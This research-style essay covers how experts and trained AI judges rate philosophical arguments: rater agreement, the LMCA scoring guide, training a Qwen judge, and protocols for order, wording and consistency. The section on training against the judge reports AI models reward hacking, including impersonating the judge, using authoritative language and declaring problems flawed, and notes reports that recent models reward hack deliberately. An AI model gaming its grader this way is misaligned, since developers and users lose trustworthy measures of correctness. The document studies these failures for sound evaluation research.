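If raters could score an argument's reasoning separately from its persuasiveness, a developer could reward only the reasoning. Researchers who study how computers can assess arguments already make this distinction. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) explain in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* that an argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. It is effective if it can persuade its audience, which depends on factors such as clarity, emotional appeal and the speaker's credibility.

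A cogent argument in this sense may still be unsound. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, quote guidelines under which a premise is acceptable if the rater sees no reason to doubt it, so a false premise would pass if it fooled the rater.

One study compared three experts (two postdoctoral researchers and a PhD student) with 108 novices (undergraduates). Both groups rated 304 arguments as low, medium or high on 15 qualities. The table shows agreement within each group as Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters.

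| Quality | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Effectiveness | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Appropriate tone and language | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Overall quality | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The experts agreed about cogency no more than the novices did, and all three experts gave the same cogency score to only 40% of the arguments. They agreed even less about clarity, emotional appeal and tone. A developer would need to measure these qualities to subtract the effect of style from a rating, so the correction would be unreliable too.

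The comparison between experts and novices is rough because the novices used simpler definitions and there were only three experts. The arguments were comments from an online debate forum, which may be harder to grade consistently than philosophical texts.

Such agreement also doesn't show that the raters judged logic and rhetoric separately. Someone who likes an argument might give it high marks for both, and a group of such people could agree perfectly. A better test would be to rewrite an argument to be more persuasive while keeping the same premises and reasoning, show each version to different experts, and see whether the cogency scores change. For the invented rater who gives half a point for every point of style, this would measure that half point.

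Ratings can agree closely and still be wrong. When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2 several times for ratings alone, its cogency scores agreed at 0.98 or higher, but the model could have made the same mistakes each time.

Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 13,952 comparisons between arguments. People recruited online had made these comparisons, judging logic, rhetoric and contribution to resolving the disagreement separately. The best model agreed with their judgments at a kappa of 0.49. Only one person had judged each pair, so it is unknown whether people would have agreed with one another more than the model agreed with them.

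The LMCA scoring guide partly separates reasoning from writing. Centrality multiplied by strength is meant to depend only on how far the critique refutes the position. Appeals to authority don't count towards strength, and irrelevant padding is scored under dead weight. But the overall score gives some credit for style. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. The published LMCA scores use these overall ratings. A developer who wanted to reward only reasoning could use the product of centrality and strength instead, though a misleading critique that fooled the rater would still score well on strength.

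### Authorship, order and wording

Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the raters, except in some early ratings, but they say it was often obvious when a language model had written one. A rater who has learned that these critiques are usually weak may mark them down before finding a flaw.

Even specialists sometimes had trouble recognizing writing by models much older than today's. In a 2023 study, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained a version of GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, then asked the model and Dennett the same ten questions. For each question, twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer from five answers, four of them from the model. They were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The experts were identifying an author, not grading arguments, so their mistakes don't show that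 the model's answers were good philosophy.

The LMCA and counterexample papers report no test of whether order or wording changed the raters' scores. By default, LMCA raters see the critiques of a position one after another, so a mediocre critique might look better after a terrible one. The critiques in the shared set of 52 were in a fixed order, so any order effect could have pushed several raters in the same direction and made them agree more. Researchers could test for this by showing half of the raters a strong critique before a mediocre one and the other half a weak critique before the same mediocre one, then comparing the two groups' scores for the mediocre critique.

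## Training a model to grade as an expert does

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a few hundred expert ratings from LMCA were enough to make a mid-sized language model much better at ranking critiques of philosophical arguments. In the sample the researchers examined, the trained model also stopped giving near-perfect scores to worthless critiques.

### From a digit to a score

Models usually grade an LMCA critique by writing out their reasoning and then giving a rating. The reasoning varies between attempts, so a stable rating takes several attempts. Grading this way also makes training harder. To teach a model to reason its way to a good rating, the researchers would have needed examples of good reasoning. Writing out reasoning is far more demanding than choosing a number, and the experts mostly recorded scores with few comments.

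The researchers therefore had the judge answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. Before a language model produces a digit, it assigns each possible digit a probability. The judge's score is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities. If the probabilities are 20% for 2, 50% for 3 and 30% for 4, the score is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4, or 3.1. This score comes out the same every time, and it can separate two critiques that would both have received a 3.

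### Why the training target is a curve

Suppose an expert gives a critique 0.35, which is about 3 on the digit scale. Training the judge to raise the probability of 3 and lower all the others would treat 4 and 9 as equally bad answers, although a second expert might easily have chosen 4. If we trained only on the expected digit, the judge could match a middling rating of 4.5 by giving 0 and 9 a probability of 50% each, as if the critique were either worthless or perfect.

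The researchers instead set a target probability for every digit, using a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If *m* is the rating on the digit scale and *w* is the width of the curve, the target for digit *k* is proportional to

*e*^(−(*k* − *m*)² / 2*w*²)

With a rating of 0.35 and a width of one digit, for example, the targets are 39% for 3, 28% for 4, 21% for 2 and less than 1% for each digit from 6 up. Training then reduces the cross-entropy between these targets, *q*, and the judge's own probabilities, *p*:

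loss = −Σ *q*(*k*) log *p*(*k*)

The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. It is small if the judge puts most of its probability on 4 and large if it puts most of it on 9.

The judge was Qwen 3.6-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The researchers trained it with LoRA, a common technique that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

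### How the researchers measured errors

The main measure is the weighted pairwise ranking error from the LMCA paper by Cooper and colleagues. It compares critiques of the same position two at a time. If the judge ranks them as the expert did, the loss is 0. If the judge reverses them, the loss is the difference between the expert's two ratings, and if it gives them equal scores, the loss is half that difference. Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02. The main rater gave the two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs 0 and 1, so reversing those gives a loss of 1. The measure averages the losses within each position and then across positions.

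This measure penalizes mistakes on close calls only lightly, which is where the expert is most likely to be wrong. It also ignores the general level of the scores, so a judge that overrated every critique by the same amount would not be penalized. The public LMCA scores that Epoch AI charts are correlations, so they can't be compared with ranking errors.

### Results

The researchers divided the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. Each time, they trained the judge for three passes through the training set and tested it on the rest. The judge's error fell in all five splits. Training closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Both Claude models wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers averaged three attempts. The five splits reuse the same dataset, so they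 are not independent tests, but a lucky split is unlikely to explain the improvement.

In a small test before training, Qwen's error was slightly higher without reasoning (0.108) than with it (0.100). The difference was larger for Opus 4.8 (0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it), so a stronger judge may lose more accuracy by answering immediately.

Three passes turned out to be too few. On one split, the researchers trained a judge for twelve passes and also tested it on critiques translated into Mandarin:

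| Training | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three passes | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve passes | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

GPT-5 got about 23% of comparisons wrong, by a weighted count, in the original LMCA paper. On the same count, the judge's error rate fell from 32% to 15%, if the critiques in this split differ in quality about as much as the paper's did. The judge trained on 262 critiques, compared with 343 for the three-pass judge, because the researchers set aside a quarter of the training positions to monitor progress.

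After twelve passes through its training set, the judge reproduced the ratings in it almost perfectly. A measure of fit had risen to 0.98, from 0.20 after three passes. The judge had more or less memorized those ratings, but that alone would not have reduced its errors on critiques it had never seen.

The result is promising, but it comes from one split of the data. Even with 255 positions, the LMCA paper reports a margin of ±0.016 on GPT-5's error, and a single test set is much smaller. The judge probably still falls short of the experts. Before discussion, the six people who rated all or part of the shared set of 52 critiques had ranking errors between 0.007 and 0.024, measured against the group's final average.

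The write-up concludes that models already have more ability to judge conceptual arguments than they normally show, and that a little training draws it out. This is plausible, since a few hundred ratings can't teach a model much philosophy, but some of the improvement could come from learning the scoring guide. Qwen was given a short prompt that mainly asks how much of a problem the critique is for the argument, while the experts followed many pages of rules. For example, a critique that only complains that the position "does not justify its claims" generally scores zero. Giving the untrained model the full guide would show how much of the improvement comes from learning these rules.

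### Fluent but worthless arguments

Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert thought were very bad. One test set had 100 critiques with an expert rating of 0.1 or less:

| Author of the critique | Number | Untrained judge's average score | Untrained judge gave 0.9 or more | Trained judge gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

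The untrained judge badly overrated critiques by both people and language models, so most of the problem was not specific to model-written text. But it gave its highest scores mainly to model-written critiques, about 17 compared with 4 by people. If authorship made no difference, a gap that wide would appear by chance about one time in forty.

The write-up offers two hypotheses. One is that the untrained judge treated a fluent, confident style as a sign of quality, as does the invented rater who adds half a point for every point of style. The other is that the dataset contains unusually deceptive model-written critiques. Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques with language models and had their best judge models rate them all. They then picked critiques on which the judges disagreed, along with some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. A worthless critique was therefore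 more likely to enter the dataset if a judge had rated it highly.

If selection explains the gap, a typical bad essay by a language model would fool Qwen less than 29% of the time. The write-up calls the selection fairly weak, since nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. But different models may well have similar blind spots.

The fall to 0% is also less impressive than it looks, because the training target discourages very high scores. Even for a perfect critique, the bell curve puts some probability on 8 and 7, and there is no digit above 9 to balance them, so the expected digit is below 9. A judge that matched its targets exactly would give a perfect critique 0.94 if the curve had a width of one digit, and 0.90 if it had a width of 1.5 digits. A trained judge might therefore rarely give worthless critiques 0.9 partly because it rarely gives any critique 0.9. The write-up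 does not report the trained judge's average score for worthless critiques, which could still be too high. The lower ranking error is better evidence of improvement, because squeezing all the scores towards the middle would not change their order.

### What rewriting and translation rule out

Training could also have replaced one shortcut with another. In LMCA, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that Cooper and her team wrote are almost always strong. The team warns that a model could probably do well on the dataset just by picking up on such differences. A judge that had learned to mark down anything that sounds like a language model would be a poor reward model, because every answer it scored would come from a language model and it might simply reward the ones that sound human.

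To test whether the judge had merely memorized phrases that appear in good or bad critiques, the researchers had it score rewritten versions of the critiques. Most got nearly the same score as before, and the judge kept its advantage over the untrained model, which rules out that explanation. The untrained model's scores hardly changed either, so particular phrases probably did not cause its errors.

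But a rewritten critique can be just as fluent and confident as the original, and may have the same length and structure. The test therefore doesn't rule out the hypothesis about fluent style, and the write-up says that the judge could be relying on superficial cues that remain after rewriting.

Translation into Mandarin is a harder test because it removes the English phrasing. After three passes, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. On the one split trained for twelve passes, it did almost as well in Mandarin as in English. The judge is therefore unlikely to be relying on English phrasing, but it could still be relying on a confident tone, which can survive translation.

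A more direct test would change the style of the critiques while keeping their reasoning, for instance by polishing the prose of worthless critiques and making strong ones clumsier. It would also be useful to check whether the trained judge gives good model-written critiques the scores they deserve.

### Learning one expert's standards

Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques in LMCA, so the judge mostly learns to predict her ratings and is mostly tested against them.

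Cooper, for example, gave the critique about people without legs at most half the score that any of three colleagues gave it. A model trained on ratings like hers could learn to give lower scores to critiques that appeal to intuition in this way. Its error, measured against those ratings, would fall even if her colleagues were right.

Cooper probably grades somewhat differently from other experts in ways a judge could learn. On the measure that combines all of a critique's scores, three colleagues' ratings differ from her first ratings by 0.14 to 0.16 on average, and GPT-5's differ by about 0.21. Part of the colleagues' difference comes from slips, which no judge could predict, but the rest may reflect consistent differences in standards. Testing the judge against other experts' ratings of new critiques would show how much of its improvement carries over to those experts.

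### Training a model against the judge

The researchers propose training a model to write critiques that the judge scores highly, then checking whether its critiques improve. They expect a major challenge to be reward hacking, where the model raises its score by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with this judge yet.

The closest existing work uses a model to grade critiques without training it on expert ratings. The grader reads the scoring guide and several critiques of the same position with their expert ratings, then rates a new critique written by another model. Cooper and colleagues describe the results as fairly accurate. But the models that wrote these critiques had not trained on the grader's scores, so they had no chance to learn what it gets wrong.

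A trained judge can do well on a fixed test set and still have weaknesses that would show up in training. Suppose it gives a near-perfect score to one worthless critique in 200. A sample of 100 worthless critiques would include none of these about 60% of the time, so the 0% in the table would not be surprising. But if a model wrote 20,000 worthless critiques during training, about 100 would get near-perfect scores, and the training would make critiques like those more common.

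*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) shows this kind of failure in mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. RLAIF is approval-based training with an AI judge in place of human raters. In ordinary RLAIF, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, use authoritative language, rely heavily on mathematical shortcuts and declare problems flawed. Wrong answers with these features earned high rewards. Debate training reduced the problem.

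Some of these tricks would be harder to detect in philosophy. Anyone who reads a few essays will notice one that impersonates the judge, but arguing that a question rests on a confusion is respectable in philosophy, and experts may disagree about whether the argument succeeds. More capable models may also find a judge's weaknesses faster. A November 2026 post by Redwood Research reported that some recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, appear to reward hack because it increases their score.

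The mathematics researchers could see that something had gone wrong because they had the right answers. With philosophical critiques, a developer would instead have to ask experts to grade examples from before and after training, without telling them which were which. If the judge's scores had risen but the experts' had not, the model would have learned to exploit the judge. The experts would still miss any trick that also worked on them.

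## Rating procedures that reduce known errors

A developer can guard against several of these errors by changing how raters work, though the evidence is stronger for some changes than for others. Cooper's team recorded how their ratings of philosophical arguments changed after rechecking and discussion. Support for the other procedures comes from arithmetic, experiments with moral verdicts, or research in other fields.

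### Order and wording

Showing critiques in random order is the easiest precaution. A balanced set of orders is slightly better, because shuffling can put the same weak critique before the same mediocre one too often. With four critiques, four raters can read them in the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, so that each critique appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others once.

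Balancing the order of answers across raters makes the average rating more accurate, but not the individual ratings. One rater may still overrate a mediocre critique because she has just read a terrible one, while a colleague may underrate it after reading a brilliant one. Balancing also doesn't change the order of cases inside an essay.

Wording effects need a different remedy, because the model being trained produces the wording. The developer could ask someone to restate each essay plainly and have raters grade the restatement. A confident tone or a moving example would then not raise the model's score. But the person restating the essay might accidentally repair a weak argument or damage a good one. And if an essay leaves out utilitarians who judge general rules, the plain version will leave them out too.

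The developer could also have raters grade both versions and discard any grade that changes. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, treating agreement across contexts, including paraphrases, as a measure of an answer's credibility. But people's scores vary even when the wording stays the same. Suppose a philosopher's scores for the same essay have a standard deviation of 1 point across readings. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. Discarding every grade that changed by more than 1 point would remove about half of this philosopher's grades, even if the wording had no effect on them.

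The average change across raters is a safer measure. With 16 raters, the typical chance error in that average is 1.4/√16, or 0.35 points, so a shift of a whole point would stand out. The two readings should be weeks apart, or raters may repeat their first score. Even then, a grade that stays the same can be wrong both times. Essays that rely on intuitions about cases would probably be discarded most often, so the model would get less training on them.

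### Rechecking, discussion and separate scores

Telling philosophers to reflect did not reduce order or framing effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, but rechecking ratings seems to catch ordinary mistakes. In the LMCA test, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings alone before the discussion. Her rechecking accounted for 71% to 85% of the total reduction in the distance between her ratings and the group's final average, and it took far less effort than the meetings. However, she may have had more to correct than her colleagues because she had rated many of the critiques under earlier versions of the scoring guide.

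Discussion helps more with misreadings, which a rater working alone may repeat. It also quickly settled some disagreements about correctness, because raters had misjudged by eye what share of a critique's claims were true. When a rater changes a score after a discussion, Cooper and colleagues keep the original score and record the reason for the change. Any developer should do the same, because the extra agreement would be worth little if most of the changes moved towards the most senior rater's score without a stated reason.

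LMCA scores correctness separately from clarity, which is meant to stop good prose from raising every other mark. Cooper and colleagues included a clarity score partly because research on debates between AI systems had identified the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are too tangled for the judge to find the flaw. If an expert scores a critique's clarity below 0.5, the combined measure uses only the clarity and overall scores, because someone who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably judge whether it is correct.

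Some model-written critiques make a correct point, apparently by accident, but the next few sentences show a misunderstanding of it. Raters disagreed about how much credit such a critique deserves, and separate scores don't settle that. Separate scores also don't help when a rater believes a clear but false claim, since the rater will give it high marks for both clarity and correctness. Nobody seems to have tested whether raters who give separate scores are less affected by style than raters who give only one.

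### Raters from opposed schools

If all the raters make the same mistake, discussion cannot remove it. Hiring raters from opposed schools of philosophy might, because a utilitarian has a strong motive to look for flaws in an objection to utilitarianism. Her approval of such an objection is also better evidence that it is sound than an opponent's approval.

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all objections to utilitarianism are sound. A utilitarian gives high marks to 60% of the sound objections and 10% of the unsound ones, while a critic of utilitarianism gives high marks to 90% of the sound ones and 50% of the unsound ones. An objection that the utilitarian marks highly is then sound 86% of the time (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1)), compared with 64% for the critic (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5)).

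Relying on grades that both schools give, and recording the rest as disputed, is more useful than averaging the two schools' scores. Averaging would cancel their leanings only if they were equally strong, and nobody can check that without knowing the right score. The evidence that opposed raters can agree is limited, though it includes the LMCA critique whose strength the raters largely agreed on despite holding opposite views of its conclusion. Opposed schools may also share errors, particularly if their members had the same teachers.

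### Practice with scored feedback

Forecasters can improve at a task that once seemed to depend on judgment that couldn't be taught. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) had volunteers estimate the probability of political events around the world. Once the outcomes were known, they graded the estimates with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Volunteers randomly assigned to a short course in probabilistic reasoning, or to a team, forecast more accurately than others.

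Moral judgments can't be scored the way forecasts can, because no event will ever show whether it was wrong to push the hiker. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that people who argue about the distant future can practise on short-term forecasts or check old ones, but ethicists never get this kind of feedback. Philosophers can learn how opinion in their field has changed, but that doesn't show whether it changed for the better.

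A developer could instead score raters against a panel's settled grades. This would teach them the scoring guide, but also the panel's mistakes. Practice on arguments with known flaws avoids that problem, though raters who get better at finding logical gaps may not get better at noticing loaded examples. The forecasting experiment also doesn't show how much scores help on their own, because forecasters who didn't take the course received scores too.

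### Consistency tests

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), one of the three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, checks whether a model's answers fit together. Cooper and colleagues ask one copy of a model for the probability of a claim, A, and another copy for the probability that A and a second claim, B, are both true. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because A is true whenever both claims are. Other items ask for preferences, which can also conflict, as when a model ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

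Let A be "fish feel pain" and B be "angling is wrong". If a model gives A 40% and gives A and B together 55%, it has made a mistake, and we can say how large it must be without knowing anything about fish. Call the right probabilities *a* and *c*, where *c* can't be higher than *a*. The two errors add up to at least

(*a* − 0.40) + (0.55 − *c*) = 0.15 + (*a* − *c*) ≥ 0.15

At least one of the answers is therefore off by 7.5 percentage points or more. Consistency is necessary in the sense that a model whose answers break the rule can't be right about both.

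Passing the test does not guarantee that a model's answers are accurate. If the right probabilities were 80% and 70%, a model that answered 30% and 20% would pass, although both answers are 50 points too low. A model that answered 74% and 76% would fail, although both are within 6 points. A model could even pass by answering 50% to everything, which would also satisfy the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. It would fail a rule that the probabilities of three incompatible answers must not add up to more than 100%, because they would add up to 150%. ACCoRD uses 18 types of rule, which makes it harder to pass with answers like these. But a perfectly consistent utilitarian and a perfectly consistent Kantian would both pass any set of consistency rules, even though at least one of them is wrong.

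*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on consistency tests, but warns against concluding that the larger models reason worse overall.

These checks still need human judgment, because someone has to confirm that the claims are related as the rule assumes. That is much easier than judging whether angling is wrong. For ACCoRD, models generated nearly 14,000 constraints and an automated process screened them, but only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved themselves count towards the index.

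Developers could test human raters in the same way, but a person remembers her earlier answers and may repeat them to be consistent, as participants in the framing experiments probably did. Developers would therefore have to spread the questions over several weeks. This isn't necessary with separate copies of a model, which don't have access to each other's answers.

### Questions with provable answers

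Some philosophical questions have provably correct answers. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule for making social choices can satisfy two attractive principles together: that society should prefer an outcome if everyone does, and that individuals should have the final say over some private matters. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* cites this result and lists several other proofs that made important advances in the field. A developer could plant an error in such a proof and see whether a rater notices the error.

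Quick checks may not be enough. Michael Dickens, who wrote the post, asked the language model Claude for three new proofs of this kind, and they passed what he called a quick sanity check. A commenter then noticed that the first proof introduced an axiom it never used, and that part of the second looked too vague to mean anything. An unused axiom suggests that the writer or model didn't keep track of the argument, though it doesn't make the proof invalid.

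To measure how often a rater is fooled, the developer could mix 40 flawed arguments with 40 sound ones. The sound ones are needed to detect a rater who avoids being fooled by rejecting everything. If a rater accepts 6 of the flawed arguments, her error rate on them is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 29%. Forty flawed arguments are therefore enough to identify a careless rater but too few to rank several good ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that language models can convince people of falsehoods as well as truths, so a rater's approval of ordinary essays couldn't replace this test.

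Gabriel Recchia won a prize, described in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, for an essay in which he proposed building datasets for skills such as detecting errors and identifying misleading statements. The philosopher Bradford Saad, one of the judges, noted that philosophers could already help with this. Chi Nguyen, another judge and an LMCA rater, thought that success would depend on exactly what the datasets contained, and that the version of the essay she read gave too little guidance.

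Dickens has also suggested including questions with provable answers in training. The model would be rewarded for approval as usual, but penalized for approval when its answer was provably wrong. The aim is a model that is disproportionately good at being correct and bad at persuading people of wrong answers.

An invented example shows how strong the penalty would have to be. Suppose a persuasive style adds 2 points of approval to any answer, and a share *f* of the model's answers are provably wrong. On those answers, the style costs 2 points instead of earning them, so its average effect on the reward is

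2(1 − *f*) − 2*f* = 2(1 − 2*f*)

If a fraction *f* = 10% of the answers are provably wrong, the style still gains 1.6 points on average. Multiplying the penalty by *k* removes the gain only when *k* is at least (1 − *f*)/*f*, which is 9 here. If the model improved until only 1% of its answers were provably wrong, *k* would have to be at least 99. If the model could distinguish the questions that had an answer key, it could answer those plainly and the rest persuasively, and no penalty would remove the gain.

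Dickens himself is unsure whether the plan would reduce or increase risk, and he expects it to fail for the same reasons he thinks reinforcement learning can't be relied on to prevent misaligned behaviour in general. He still suspects there is some way to train for correctness without persuasiveness. Developers could start more simply, by rewarding correctness directly on provable questions.

### What philosophers' judgment is for

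How much these measures matter depends partly on what philosophers' ratings are supposed to provide. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He sees philosophy as a way of extending concepts such as honesty to unfamiliar cases, which AI systems will often encounter. He expects advanced systems to become capable of this eventually, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it in the way people would endorse.

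Carlsmith thinks human judgment may partly set the standard, because there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to cases such as medical experiments on pigs. He would start with excellent human examples, preferably of people applying a principle to a live case, and with the best human evaluation available. Developers would then use scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate work they couldn't judge unaided.

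The framing experiments don't refute this view, since a philosopher would hardly endorse on reflection a verdict that depends on whether people are "saved" or "die". But they show that her rating can be poor evidence of what she would endorse. Carlsmith raises a similar problem about manipulation. An AI system might foresee that a person's answer would depend on how it described the situation, so it couldn't settle the question just by asking. However, he doesn't think people must solve philosophy before building such systems, and points out that many philosophical mistakes do limited harm.

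In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a personal guest post published by Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives philosophers a more temporary role. The blogger estimates a roughly 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. In the post's "escalating ladder" plan, philosophers grade AI systems on competence, not on whether they agree with the systems' conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognize better philosophy than they can write, as readers of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit do.

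The post proposes treating agreement among separately trained systems as a sign of truth. But systems trained on the same philosophers' grades might agree because they have learned the same blind spots. A second plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, largely avoids this problem. Developers would train systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or simplicity. They would choose the system that did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, without using philosophers' grades, and then ask it philosophical questions. The post concedes that this could fail if the right moral view depends on starting with the right intuitions, since careful reasoning might only make mistaken beliefs more consistent.

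Cooper and colleagues, at Redwood Research and Anthropic, make a more practical case. They argue that much of the work of reducing risks from AI, such as deciding how to govern it, can't be tested by experiment in time, and that models tend to be worse at tasks nobody can verify. Improving models at this work requires a way to measure how well they do it. Expert grades of arguments carry the most weight in the index, so the measurement depends mostly on philosophical judgment. Shared errors among a few raters therefore matter more here than in Shulman's plan, and consistency tests can't fully compensate for them.

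### An illustrative protocol

The following example combines most of these measures. Its procedure and results are invented. A developer wants to know how much the bystander essay and the infinity essay each damage utilitarianism. It hires 16 philosophers, eight of them consequentialists.

1. Each rater judges the 80 short arguments with known answers, and the developer replaces anyone who is often fooled or who rejects many sound arguments.
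2. A philosopher who isn't a rater restates both essays plainly, and another checks that the premises and reasoning are unchanged.
3. Each rater grades one version of each essay. There are two versions of each and two possible orders, which makes eight combinations, and one rater from each school gets each combination. She scores the plausibility of the premises, the support they give the conclusion, clarity and overall damage to utilitarianism, then rechecks her scores.
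4. Six weeks later, after grading other essays, she grades the versions she hasn't seen, in the opposite order.
5. The raters discuss large disagreements. Anyone who changes a score must name the point she had missed, and the developer keeps the original.

The table shows the average scores for damage to utilitarianism, out of 10, before discussion.

| Essay | Version | Consequentialists | Other raters | All raters |
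|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Original | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Infinity | Plain | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Bystander | Original | 5.4 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Bystander | Plain | 4.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 |

The bystander essay scores slightly higher than the infinity essay in the original wording. In plain wording, its score drops by 1.2 points, more than three times the chance error of 0.35, while the infinity essay's score drops by 0.2, which could easily be chance. The developer should therefore use the plain scores, so that the model gets no credit for whatever made the original bystander essay more convincing.

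Restating the essays in plain wording doesn't remove the disagreement between the schools. The consequentialists still give the bystander essay 2 points less than the others do, and the separate scores show that the gap comes from the premise that killing the bystander is wrong. If discussion doesn't narrow the gap, the developer should record that premise as disputed instead of treating 5.3 as the right grade. The developer can still train the model on the infinity essay's score, which is almost the same in both schools, but shouldn't train the reward model to rank that essay higher, because only the consequentialists clearly think it's better.

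The full procedure takes 64 gradings for two essays. LMCA raters spent about 5 to 15 minutes on each short critique, so the grading alone would take about 5 to 16 hours, and longer for full essays. A developer would probably run the full procedure on a small sample to find out how much wording and school affect its raters, then use a version with fewer gradings for the rest.
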